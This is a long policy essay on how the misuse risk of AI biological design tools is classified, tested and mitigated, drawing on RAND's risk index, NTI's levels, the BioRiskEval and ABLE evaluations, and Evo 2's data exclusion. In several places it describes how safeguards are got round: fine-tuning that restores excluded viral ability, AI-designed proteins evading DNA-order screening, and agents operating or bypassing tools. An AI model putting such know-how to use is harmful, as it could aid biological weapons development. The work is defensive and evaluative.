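The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools is the most systematic attempt at such judgements so far. Toby Webster and colleagues published it in September 2025 for RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They sorted tools into eight types. Four are defined by what they design: viral vectors (viruses altered to carry genes into cells), proteins, small molecules, and genes or whole genomes. Three more cover the properties of pathogens, the interaction between pathogens and their hosts, and the immune system, including vaccine design. The eighth type plans, simulates or automates experiments.

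*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the team found 890 tools in the scientific literature, took 196 from experts' suggestions and added 45 through a targeted search. That makes 1,131, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the total as 1,107. The team thought 367 of the tools might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 of those for close assessment. It wanted a mix of tasks, model designs and misuse-relevant capabilities, so the 57 are neither a random sample nor simply the most dangerous tools.

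RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assessed each of the 57 tools on two dimensions. The first was misuse-relevant capability, meaning how far the tool could contribute to the kinds of harm associated with its type. For example, a tool that predicts pathogen properties could help identify traits that make a pathogen more virulent, and a tool that automates experiments could help produce a harmful agent in larger quantities. The second was maturity and availability, meaning how well developed the tool is and how easily someone could get it. The index combined the two into a composite score with three bands. It rated 13 tools red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

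The index is best known for finding that 23% of the leading tools (13 of 57) had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those (8 of 13) were fully open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats both percentages. The second is based on so few tools that reclassifying one would move it by about eight points.

Neither figure describes the whole field. The red tools are about 1% of the 1,131 that the team found, but nobody assessed the other 1,074, so the true share could be much higher. The 61.5% is also partly circular because availability counts towards the composite score, which makes an open tool more likely to land in the red band than an equally capable closed one. Chan and colleagues report a more useful result from the same analysis. Treating the two dimensions separately, they found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility.

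A legislator could not simply attach duties to the red band, because a professor couldn't look up whether her model was in it. The *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* points out that the index doesn't name the tools it covers, presumably because a list of the most dangerous ones would help people who want to misuse them. Attaching duties to the eight types wouldn't work either. The same paper reports that protein engineering had more tools in need of immediate action than any other type, but it is also one of the most common things academics build models for. A duty on the whole type would cover hundreds of harmless models to reach a handful of dangerous ones.

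### Four levels and three aggravating factors

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out four risk levels that a developer could apply to its own model. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, after interviews with tool developers and biosecurity experts. To assign a level, the developer finds its tool's type, reads a short list of misuse scenarios adapted from the Global Risk Index, and considers how far its model could help bring one about. It then checks for three factors that can raise the level.

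The first factor is new experimental data. Good measurements of what pathogens do are scarce, so a model trained or tested on new ones may have abilities that no other model has. Large datasets, or repeated rounds of experiment and retraining, raise more concern. The second factor is novelty, the ability to design working molecules very unlike those in nature. The concern grows if laboratory tests have confirmed that the molecules work. The third is generality, the ability to make predictions or designs for a wide range of organisms.

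| Level | NTI's example |
|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that uses protein sequences and structures to predict whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules |
| 2, low | A general foundation model of protein or genome sequences from across the living world, without experimental validation |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of adeno-associated virus, a common gene-therapy vector, that can evade existing immunity, and that probably won't generalise to other viruses |
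| 4, high | A model of high-risk pathogen genomes, validated with new experimental data on how different variants function |

Ranking these examples by compute would nearly reverse their order. Evo 2 used far more compute than most biological models, yet a model of its kind resembles the level 2 example. A group with one graphics processor and the right data could build a level 4 model.

The levels don't follow from adding up the factors. The level 2 example is as general as a model can be, while the level 3 example is narrow. Carter and Butchello evidently give more weight to how close a model comes to a misuse scenario than to its breadth, which seems sensible. But they assign no weights and describe the guidance as a starting point, so two developers with the same facts could reach different levels without misreading the framework.

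### A short list of dangerous abilities

A narrower approach would leave out most models. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) want evaluators to start with abilities that could enable, speed up or simplify the creation of something transmissible enough to cause a pandemic, or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. Toxins and pathogens that don't spread can kill many people, but the harm is self-limiting, so they come later. The researchers took their categories of risky experiment from American policy on dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research that others could readily misapply to cause serious harm, and gave examples of a matching AI capability for each category.

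The researchers recommended evaluating what a model can do to change a pathogen's properties, whichever pathogen is involved. They rejected relying on a list of regulated pathogens. Such lists draw clear lines that are easy to follow, and they work well for controlling access to the organisms themselves. But biologists can now move traits from one organism to another, and a model might help create something that is on no list.

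Bloomfield and others made a related proposal in 2024. According to the summary in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a government would identify the riskiest biological design tools and require a risk assessment and suitable safeguards only for those.

A short list suits academics well because a group that predicts how drugs bind to proteins, or makes enzymes tolerate heat, would have no duties under it. Pannu and colleagues report that only one of their example capabilities, generating viral variants that evade immunity, had been fully achieved and confirmed by experiment when they wrote. They also say it would be worth knowing if measurement showed that the vast majority of models had none of these capabilities.

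The researchers did not set thresholds. They call the capabilities they list generic and say that someone must still turn each into a standard evaluation, with a pass mark fixed in advance and an action attached to it. Until then, a developer cannot know from the list how much of an ability is too much. The list also covers risks other than pandemics, such as the design of more toxic molecules. The researchers want every listed ability assessed, with priority given to those that could lead to a pandemic.

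### Classifying one university model

The invented university group's model, which predicts how mutations change a virus's surface protein, is a useful test case for NTI's framework. Suppose the virus causes ordinary colds, and the group checked the model's predictions by measuring 300 altered versions of the protein in its own laboratory. Two assessors, both honest and competent biologists, apply the framework to the model.

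| Question | Lenient assessor | Strict assessor |
|---|---|---|
| What type of tool is it? | Vaccine design | Pathogen property prediction |
| How close is it to a misuse scenario? | Not very, since the virus causes colds | Fairly close, since the ability may carry over to more dangerous relatives |
| Does it use new experimental data? | A little, collected once | Yes, on how viral variants function |
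| Does it produce novel designs? | No, it scores mutations that a user enters | Partly, since scores help a user to choose among designs |
| Is it general? | No, it covers one virus | Unknown, since nobody has tried it on others |
| Which level? | 2 | 3, or 4 if the ability does carry over |

Most of the disagreement depends on whether the model works on other viruses. The group can't answer this factual question without testing the model on data from a more dangerous virus, which it may have good reasons not to do. The choice of type also matters because the same model can serve a therapeutic purpose or a harmful one. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* illustrates this with a model that designs antibodies against influenza. A developer will naturally describe its tool by the purpose it had in mind.

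The disagreement would remain under a different set of tiers. Chan and colleagues rate ten capabilities from low to high, placing protein design in the moderate tier and altering a protein's function in the high tier. The group's model could help with either.

At level 2, the lab could give the weights to anyone who registered and seemed legitimate. At level 4, it would have to check each applicant's specific project and forbid further sharing, and someone would have to keep doing this after the grant ran out. Even under the lenient assessor's answer, the group could not release the model as planned, because NTI would allow unrestricted release of the full model only at level 1.

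The same disagreement would matter more under Pannu and colleagues' list. The group has no duties if the lenient assessor is right, but if the strict one is right, its model has one of the few abilities that matter most and should not be released before an evaluation. A short list exempts more developers, but the few whose models fall near the threshold face a larger jump in duties.

### Developers as their own assessors

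In practice there would seldom be two assessors. The group would classify its own model, probably in the week before it submitted the paper.

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers lack the expertise and money for a full assessment. A good assessor knows how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, what other resources an attacker could use alongside the model, and what sorts of people might attempt an attack. The misuse scenarios are meant to stand in for some of this knowledge, but several apply only to agents with "significant weaponization or harm potential", and a vaccine researcher would need much of the missing expertise to identify those agents.

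The group also gains from a low score. At level 1 it can post everything, satisfy the journal and collect citations, while level 3 brings years of administrative work that doesn't earn anyone tenure. Pannu and colleagues note that academic norms and incentives already favour open release of code and weights. The volunteers have an even stronger motive to score low, since their whole purpose is to give everyone a copy, and a high score would mean they should never have started. A high score affects the startup less because it keeps its weights private anyway, though every extra check may lose it a customer.

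Most of the answers in the table above are defensible, and a developer who takes the lenient one each time will end up with a low level without having to lie. The index offers some indirect evidence of how developers treat hazard. If they were already weighing it when they decided how to release their tools, the more dangerous tools should be harder to get, but there was no such pattern among the 57. The sample is small, however, and nobody had asked those developers to classify anything, so a formal duty might change their behaviour.

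Having outsiders audit some of the scores would help, but the auditors would need the same scarce specialists. An audit that raised a model from level 1 to level 3 after its weights were public would also come too late to do anything about that model, although it might make the next developer more careful.

### Levels that change after release

A score that was correct when assigned can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and laboratory tests showed that 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. These viruses don't infect people. But under NTI's framework, experimental confirmation of novel designs is a reason to consider a higher level, so the experiment strengthened the case for raising Evo 2's level even though its published weights had not changed.

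Fine-tuning has a more direct effect, because it changes the model. Chan and colleagues also describe a study in which fine-tuning modestly restored some of the virus-related ability that Evo 2's makers had tried to leave out. A capability-based duty handles this better than the EU's compute test for modifications, because it applies to anyone who adds a hazardous ability, however little computation that took. The volunteers who fine-tuned the university's model would have to classify the result themselves.

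The original developer's duty is less clear. If it scores only the model it has made, it can release a harmless base model that others make dangerous within days. If it must score everything the model could become, nearly every general protein or genome model moves up a level or two, including those that thousands of scientists rely on. Counting only the changes that a competent outsider could make with public data seems a fair compromise, but it requires even more of the expertise that the developer lacks.

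Combinations of models are harder still to account for, because nobody has to alter any of the models. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, covers AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out a series of steps with other software. According to the brief, recent evaluations indicate that agents can already make an initial choice among biological tools and operate them, which may lower the expertise a user needs. More people may therefore be able to use a tool that only a specialist could run last year. Zakaria warned that fixed categories miss risks that arise where technologies combine.

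Risk also depends on who is using the model. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a separate RAND scoring tool that combines an assessment of the actor's capacity with the risks of particular biological modifications. Chan and colleagues likewise note that in their own tiers, protein design is a moderate concern by itself but a greater one in the hands of an insider or someone with access to DNA synthesis. A developer who has posted the weights can't take into account who the user is.

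A tool's hazard can also fall as safeguards improve. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who found that AI-designed proteins could escape the checks that DNA makers run on orders. The researchers disclosed the weakness, and revised checks caught far more of the designs. A tool that was dangerous mainly because of that weakness would then deserve a lower score.

These are all reasons to score models repeatedly, but a group with no continuing staff can't do that. The professor is unlikely to reread the framework every year for a paper published three years ago.

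Governments could do the rescoring instead of developers. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* proposes that governments regularly survey the scientific literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities in existing tools. This would spare small developers the work, remove their conflict of interest, and apply one standard to everybody. But a survey of published work would find a model only after its release, too late to prevent that release, though the findings could inform rules for later models.

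RAND is developing a continuously updated version of its index, the Risk Index Observatory, in which software would find new tools and sort them for expert review. It also plans a calculator for developers, who would enter their model's characteristics and release plans and receive a risk estimate with suggested safeguards. RAND says this will not function as a safety certificate. The calculator could make scores more consistent, since every developer would answer the same questions and have their answers weighted the same way, but it could not determine whether the lenient or the strict answer to a question was right.

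### Whether the threats are clear enough to rank

Some researchers doubt that anyone knows enough to assign levels. To rank models by danger, an assessor needs a threat model, which is an account of who would use the tool, for which step of an attack, and what they could not have done without it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on threat models and found it young, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. The available studies suggested that the biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. If the review is right about the research, a four-level scale makes guesses look precise, and a lab could lose a year's work because of a guess.

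Since that review was published nearly two years ago, the viable virus genomes and the weakness in DNA screening have made some of the threats less speculative. But as of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments had confirmed it. They call their tiers a heuristic, not a validated scoring system. Carter and Butchello likewise say that best practices for assigning levels don't yet exist. So the objection holds against fine distinctions, because nobody has shown that a level 3 model is more dangerous than a level 2 model.

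It has much less force against a rough filter, which only has to pick out the models that plainly need no further attention. Experts who disagree about whether the university group's model belongs at level 2 or level 4 would agree at once about a model that makes enzymes work in cold water. The index team picked 57 tools from those with potential frontier capabilities, and even among these, about half needed no immediate action. The share in the whole field is probably larger. Carter and Butchello also expect fewer tools at the upper levels than at the lower ones.

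A developer could apply such a filter without any biosecurity training. The questions might include whether the model learned from data on viruses, bacteria or toxins that harm people, animals or crops, and whether its purpose is to predict or design the properties of such agents. Most people who build models for drug discovery or industrial enzymes could answer both in a few minutes. Because the questions concern facts about the data and the project, a false answer would be easier to expose than a generous judgement. Only about 3% of the models in Epoch AI's survey used GISAID's virus sequences. Counting models that used other pathogen data would raise that share, but probably not enough to include most of the field.

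The filter would stop many harmless projects, including a good deal of vaccine research, and would miss general protein models that are useful for causing harm even though their developers never thought about pathogens. A third question, whether the model covers a very wide range of organisms, would catch some of those models. It would also cover the developers of widely used base models, who tend to be better staffed than the people who fine-tune them.

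If the filter stops a model, an outside reviewer rather than the developer should choose between level 2 and level 4. The university group can truthfully report what data it used and what it built the model to do. The reviewer would then have to decide how dangerous the model is, and would want to see what it can do.

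## Testing for hazardous capabilities without an evaluation team

Some of what a reviewer needs to know about a biological model can only be learned by running it. Frontier developers have departments for this, but very few developers of biological models have tried it. Only about 2% of the models in Epoch AI's survey came with any risk-related evaluation. A small lab can't assemble a panel of weapons specialists like Anthropic's, but it can do some useful testing in a week if it picks the right comparison and knows which result means it should call someone.

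### From a misuse scenario to a number

A test starts from a misuse scenario, such as someone using the model to find mutations that help a virus escape immunity. *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 proposal for government testing by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, points out that making new pathogens to see whether a model can design them may itself be dangerous. Evaluators therefore choose a proxy, a safer task that draws on the same ability and produces a score. They also run existing, freely available tools on the task, because a model that does no better than those tools adds little danger. Someone who understands both the biology and the threat then has to judge what the difference in scores means.

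BioRiskEval, a public set of tests for models of DNA sequences, shows what such proxies look like. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built it around three abilities. The most basic is modelling the sequences of viruses that infect humans, which they measure by perplexity. Perplexity is a model's average uncertainty about each letter, given the letters before it. For a sequence of L letters:

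perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ log p(letter | earlier letters) )

BioRiskEval has about 10.2 million virus sequences for testing how well a model predicts the next DNA letter. A model that guesses evenly among the four letters scores 4, and one that always predicts the correct letter with certainty scores 1. A low score suggests that the model has learned what such viruses look like.

Another test uses 156,178 altered virus proteins from 16 laboratory datasets. Biologists had already measured how well each variant worked, so the evaluator only has to check whether the model ranks the variants in the same order. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last test compares the model's virulence predictions with 369 records for influenza strains.

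None of these numbers measures danger directly. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* notes that tests of generated genomes mostly check how statistically similar they are to real ones, and that many of these tests resemble tests of recall. Similarly, a model may score well on perplexity because its training data contained close relatives of the test virus. Ranking mutations is closer to a misuse scenario, but vaccine designers need the same ability. The virulence test has so few records that a small difference between two models means little.

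Laboratory tests can settle whether designs work, but they cost much more than scoring designs on a computer. The safe way to run them is with a harmless stand-in, as in the experiment with AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers started from ΦX174, one such virus, according to Scientific American. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) reports that they synthesised 285 designs, of which 16 were viable, a success rate of about 6%. Computer scores had not established that rate. But it applies to viruses that infect bacteria, and nobody should run the experiment that would show whether it holds for viruses that infect humans.

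### Why chatbot tests do not carry over

Evaluators usually test a chatbot by asking it sets of expert questions, counting how often it refuses harmful requests, and running trials in which novices attempt a task with and without its help. The first two tests don't work on a protein model, which can't answer questions or refuse requests. If someone types a question about growing viruses into ESM-2, the software will read the letters as a protein sequence.

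Testing a protein-design program on novices is feasible but could give misleading results. Active Site and METR, two evaluation groups, have run a randomised trial of how much language models help novices with biological work. If they gave the same novices a protein-design program, most would probably get stuck installing it, and the trial would show no benefit. But the trial would not measure how much the program helps experienced virologists, who are more likely to use it. A trial with experienced virologists is possible, but they are scarce and expensive.

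Expert ratings don't transfer easily to biological models either. Anthropic's biologists could read an answer and rate it, but nobody can tell whether a protein would work by reading its sequence of 300 amino acids, so a biological model needs tests that compare its output with measurements. Aharony finds less published work of this kind than one might expect and attributes this to a shortage of people who can do it, most of whom are still training in universities or earning large salaries in industry.

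### What Evo 2's developers tested

Evo 2 has one of the fullest pre-release assessments of any biological model. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) from the training data. They then tested whether this had weakened the model (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*).

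| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity on viruses of eukaryotes | High, so the model predicts these sequences poorly |
| Ranking mutations in proteins from human viruses | No correlation with laboratory measurements |
| Direct attempts to make the model produce human-virus proteins | Output essentially random |
| Accuracy of predictions about human genetic variants across ancestries | Comparable across populations |

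The ancestry check concerns fairness in medicine, not weapons. The other three fit the misuse scenario well, and an outside group, Wei and colleagues, has since repeated one of them. The smaller Evo 2 model's average correlation on their mutation datasets was 0.034, close to zero. ESM-2, whose developers did not filter out such viruses, did clearly better. Evo 2's developers had therefore described the model they released accurately.

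The tests did not show what the model could do after fine-tuning, which Brixi and colleagues warned might get around the exclusion. A developer who plans to post weights should treat a good score as evidence only about the model as released.

Four of the paper's 52 authors carried out the safety, security and ethics work: Steven Dillmann, Madelena Ng, Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, all at Stanford. Three of them had also signed the 2024 proposal for government testing, and Pannu later led the paper that listed dual-use capabilities of concern. So the Evo 2 team recruited people who had already criticised the lack of testing in the field, including what happened after the first Evo, when other scientists quickly retrained the published model on viruses that infect humans. (Those viruses were benign.)

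The assessors brought outside expertise, but their review was not independent because they had co-authored the paper that announced the model. Ng and Hernandez-Boussard had also co-authored the first Evo paper. Still, recruiting specialists as co-authors may be the most practical part of the example for a small lab to copy. The checks used data that biologists had already published, and a university group that can't afford a consultant can offer a biosecurity specialist authorship instead. Finding a specialist is harder. Stanford had several, but most universities that train protein models probably have none.

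Other developers have not tested their models but have argued that they are safe. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model of virus genomes that its developers judged to be low-risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans and 1% infect mammals. The training data in *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* included human pathogens, but the developers argued that the models were safe because they turn sequences into numerical summaries for later analysis and were not built to write new sequences.

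These statements are better than silence because outsiders can dispute them, but neither is strong evidence. A model can still learn from a small share of its data, and the developers could have checked what it learned by comparing its performance on human viruses with its performance on the rest. As for the second statement, two of BioRiskEval's three tests measure prediction, so a model that generates nothing can still have an ability that matters for misuse.

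### When an agent operates the tool

Many biological models come as a folder of code with a few lines of instructions, and until recently this kept most people from using them. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can now run these models in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*. All five researchers work at SecureBio, a non-profit that also helped build BioRiskEval.

In ABLE, an agent has to redesign a protein from a virus that infects humans. One task is to write a plan, and eight more cover the steps of the work, including finding the protein's structure, choosing suitable software, running ProteinMPNN (which proposes amino-acid sequences for a given structure) and picking the best designs from AlphaFold 3's predictions. At each step, the agent is given any correct answers it needs from earlier steps, so an early mistake doesn't affect later ones.

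Fifteen language models attempted each task ten times. Seven of them, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every time. Eleven researchers with a doctorate or comparable experience did three of the tasks without AI help. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | Time allowed for humans | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work | 1 hour | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
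| Run the design tool | 4 hours | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choose the best designs | 2 hours | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Agents matched or beat the experts on most of this work, but one hour is a short time to write a plan, and eleven experts are a small sample. Experts who had used such tools before averaged 0.94 at running ProteinMPNN, while the other four averaged 0.72. That difference is consistent with agents mainly helping biologists who lack computing experience, but four people are a small group.

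Models did much worse on whole projects. Cai and colleagues estimate the chance of completing all eight steps by multiplying the rates of perfect scores on each step. For Gemini 3 Pro, the only model with at least one perfect score on every step, this gives 1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6, or about 3%. The two rates of 0.3 are for working out which parts of the protein must stay the same and for choosing a design strategy, both of which need biological judgement.

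The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The researchers installed the software beforehand, so the agents didn't have to do that tedious, error-prone job, and nobody made the designs in a laboratory. On the other hand, none of the fifteen models is newer than about the end of 2025, and current ones are considerably better at long computer tasks. A refusal also doesn't show that a model is incapable of the task. Kimi K2, whose weights are public, averaged 0.48 at running the design tool, but 0.96 when the researchers excluded attempts that ended early.

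ABLE measures how easy a tool is to use, not how much harm it could do. Greater ease of use is still a problem for small developers, because difficulty of use was a safeguard they didn't have to build. ProteinMPNN's developers changed nothing, yet more people can now run it. The university group may have assumed that its poorly documented code would interest only a few dozen specialists. It should now assume that anyone who downloads the code has competent programming help.

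The Frontier Model Forum's July brief warns that, besides opening tools to less skilled people, agents may help experts do things that were impractical before, for example by combining several tools. The brief recommends testing agents and tools together, since each may look harmless alone. It adds that an agent may ignore or get around barriers inside a single tool, so the tool's developer can't solve the problem by adding such barriers.

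Frontier developers are the right people to run these combined tests because they have the agents and the staff, and they already test each new release. A professor can't repeat an assessment every time a company launches a better agent. The brief says only that "some" frontier developers "may be" well placed to run the tests, which doesn't commit any of the Forum's member companies. Even willing companies would test the popular tools and miss most of the thousand or more others. If someone runs an agent with public weights on their own computer, no company monitors how it is used.

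### Who could test for a small lab

The obvious places for a lab to seek testing are two government institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. OpenAI has worked with both, according to a company post that the Frontier Model Forum cites, but a large firm's arrangements are a poor guide to what a university lab can expect. Before it sets a release date, a lab should ask whether the institute accepts academic biological models for testing, what it charges and how long the wait is. The wait may matter most, since a doctoral student can lose the credit for being first because of a six-month delay.

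AISI's Inspect software, which SecureBio used to run ABLE, is already free under an open-source licence, so a lab can use it without arranging it with AISI. It suits tests of language models and agents, so it would help a lab find out whether an agent can operate the lab's tool, but not what information about viruses the tool encodes.

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a firmer approach for the United States, in which a federal agency would test a narrow class of models before release against thresholds fixed in advance. The agency would presume in favour of openness and have enough money to work quickly. It would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on very large biological datasets, and smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that few people can access. No biological model meets the compute threshold, so in practice whether a model was tested would depend on its training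 data. The invented university group, with its small dataset on a cold virus, would probably be exempt, but a similar lab working on a virus with pandemic potential might not be.

Among non-profits, SecureBio has the most relevant experience, but it could not serve everyone because its evaluations take so much expert time and funding. The human comparison in ABLE alone allowed up to 77 hours of paid expert time for three of the nine tasks, and two philanthropic funders supported the project. A lab would have to ask SecureBio the same questions about eligibility, price and delay. RAND Europe's observatory offers a different kind of help, since it relies on literature reviews and does not run the models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have started a working group on evaluation practice, which could eventually give small developers a common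 standard to follow.

Shared benchmarks are the only option here that developers can use without waiting. Anyone can download BioRiskEval's code and pay only for computing time. By a rough estimate, one graphics processor could score all 156,178 protein variants in less than a day, even with the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The benchmark works best for DNA models, but protein models can also use its mutation data, which began as protein data. It does not cover models that design small molecules, which are a large part of the field.

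Whoever does the testing has to finish before the weights are public. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes using an embargo period for evaluation, and adds that evaluators should consider what a model might gain from more biological data. Journal review can serve as the embargo only if the lab withholds the weights until review ends. It would have come too late for Evo 2, because outsiders were already experimenting with the downloaded model in 2025 and *Nature* did not publish *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* until March 2026.

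### When the result is itself a hazard

A lab that publishes a worrying score shows anyone seeking a dangerous ability which model to download. The score may also reveal which ability to look for and how to measure progress towards it. But if labs publish only reassuring scores, readers will learn to treat a missing score as a warning, and researchers won't find out how common dangerous abilities are.

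Cai and colleagues published the scores but withheld the virus, the property the agents had to change and the scoring method. Outsiders can compare the fifteen models but can't repeat the test or check the scoring. That loss is significant but probably worth accepting when the task is to make a viral protein more harmful. Wei and colleagues released their code, which lets any lab test its own models but also helps anyone with bad intentions compare models. Their material came from public databases, so releasing it exposed less.

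A third approach comes from computer security, where researchers first report a flaw to the people who can fix it and publish once it is fixed. Microsoft describes a response of this kind to the weakness in DNA makers' screening, and its Paraphrase Project also led to a modified form of peer review. This approach suits screening software, which DNA makers can update, but a model's developer cannot update copies that strangers already have, so delaying publication would not make it safe.

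Another reason to test early is that a bad result found before release endangers nobody as long as the lab keeps both the result and the weights private. The lab should decide beforehand who will see the scores, and keep that list short. If the result is worrying, the lab can send the details privately to a specialist and say publicly only that it tested the model and has delayed the release. Aharony likewise argues against publishing everything by default, and thinks some questions may not be worth answering.

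### A test that fits into a week

The university group could do the following with one graphics processor and a colleague from outside the project.

| Step | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Write the scenario | Note what data the model learned from, what it outputs and the likeliest misuse. Fix the result that would stop the release, and who will see it. | 1 day |
| Run the proxy | Score the model on existing public measurements from human viruses that were not in its training data. | 1–2 days |
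| Compare | Run the best free tools on the same data. | 1 day |
| Try an agent | See whether a commercial agent can install and run the model on a harmless protein. | Half a day |
| Get a second reading | Have the outside colleague check the answers and look for generous assumptions. | Half a day |

The choice of test viruses matters. The group's model will almost certainly beat ESM-2 on the cold virus, since that is the point of the paper, but the lenient and strict assessors disagreed about whether the ability carries over to the virus's more dangerous relatives. The group can investigate this using existing measurements, without a new experiment on any virus, though the answer may be sensitive and should stay private.

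Developers have to compare a new model with tools that anyone can download. If volunteers rebuild a model that its makers keep behind an API, releasing their version would give everyone an ability that only approved users had. Volunteers who compare it with the original may miss this, because they will find that their version is no better. Labs should also keep the same free tools as the baseline for a few years. Otherwise each new model can pass by being only slightly better than the last, even as the field's capabilities grow substantially.

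The group should call in outside experts if its model outperforms the best free tool on viruses that weren't in the model's training data, by more than chance would explain. It can check this by resampling the test datasets many times and seeing whether the advantage persists. It should also call them in if no suitable public data or comparable tool exists, because then it can't tell how much the model adds. Success in the agent trial doesn't trigger a review by itself, but it means the group can no longer argue that only specialists could use the model.

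A model that passes may still be dangerous. The test covers one scenario, doesn't account for later changes to the weights, and is of little use for models that design small molecules or toxins. It would catch a model that is unusually capable with viruses when the small lab that built it hasn't noticed. The lab would then have to hold back the weights while it waits for a specialist, even if the paper is ready to submit.

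## Safeguards in models whose weights are public

If the specialist decides that the group's model is too capable with viruses, a law or company policy will usually require the group to add safeguards. A frontier developer builds most of its safeguards into the service around the model. A lab that posts its weights runs no such service, so it can only use safeguards that are part of the model itself, and it has to add them before anyone downloads the model.

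### Safeguards that stay on the server

Epoch AI found that, among frontier language models with safeguards, 95% filter requests or outputs and 62% restrict access. A filter is usually a separate program that reads the request before the model does, or the answer before the user does. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter. The developer could include a filter in the download, but the user would decide whether to run it.

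Account monitoring depends on logs. Anthropic could block the scientists it was worried about in September because their queries passed through its servers. A downloaded model runs on the user's machine, so the developer sees no queries and has no account to close.

A company can also withdraw a hosted model or correct it for every user at once. A lab that has published its weights can delete the files from the hosting site, but anyone with a copy can keep it, alter it and post it again. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, add that licence terms are a poor substitute for this control. They cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids. A university's legal office is unlikely to enforce a licence more effectively than Meta's.

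Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, points out that people can tamper with closed models too. But a company that hosts its model can usually repair a weakness once it learns of it, which a lab can't do after posting its weights.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* connects this to Collingridge's dilemma, from a 1980 book on controlling technology. Early on, people can still steer a technology but know little about it, and they have less control by the time they know more. The developer of a hosted model can learn from its use and still act on what it learns. A developer who releases a model's weights gives up nearly all control that day, before anyone has seen what other people will build with them.

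### Leaving data out of training

Data exclusion is the best-documented safeguard for open models. A model learns from examples, so removing a group of viruses from its training data should make it worse at predicting and designing those viruses. The evidence comes mainly from three models.

*Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo* describes how Nguyen, Poli and colleagues chose viral sequences to train Evo, the DNA model that preceded Evo 2. They wanted viruses that infect bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) but not viruses that infect eukaryotes. They started from a public virus database and kept a taxonomic group only if the database linked it at least twice to a bacterial or archaeal host. They then inspected the remaining groups and removed any that belonged to 19 families or 12 orders of virus. Finally, they dropped sequences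 whose classification was too vague to show what the virus infects. They called the exclusion a precaution and released the model openly to promote transparency and start a discussion with other scientists.

The account of ESM3-open here is second-hand, taken from *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper for EBRC, an engineering-biology consortium.

| Model | What the developers left out | Performance on viruses | Performance elsewhere |
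|---|---|---|---|
| Evo | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human-virus proteins | Better than the other DNA and RNA models tested on bacterial proteins |
| ESM3-open | Sequences similar to proteins of potential concern, including proteins found only in viruses | Significantly worse on viral proteins than ESM3-small, which had no such filter | No significant loss, according to Rivera |
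| Evo 2 | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | High perplexity, no correlation with measured mutations, near-random output | Close to the best protein models on bacterial and human proteins, and ahead of other models on RNA that does not code for proteins |

Evo's result is the hardest to interpret. Its training data covered only bacteria, archaea, their viruses and small loops of DNA called plasmids, and the model also failed to predict the effects of mutations in human proteins. Its weakness on human viruses may therefore come partly from the lack of any animal or plant DNA in that data.

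Evo 2 is a better test because its training data did include animals and plants. It predicts the effects of mutations in human proteins well but fails on proteins from viruses that infect humans, most likely because its training data excluded those viruses. Brixi and colleagues also tested the model on random 512-letter pieces of the genomes of viruses on an American government list of dangerous agents. Its predictions were consistently more uncertain for these than for harmless viruses or viruses that infect bacteria.

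The most useful comparison is between ESM3-open and ESM3-small, a related model trained on unfiltered data, but Rivera gives no figure for the difference. Evo 2's developers compared it with other teams' models and with the first Evo, because training a second Evo 2 on unfiltered data would have cost millions of dollars.

Excluding some viruses from Evo 2's training data did little harm to its general performance because the model had so much other DNA to learn from. This may not hold for smaller projects, since most academic groups work with scarce data. Experts whom the Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed for an earlier report, which Rivera cites, agreed that leaving out data can weaken a model generally, especially where data is already scarce.

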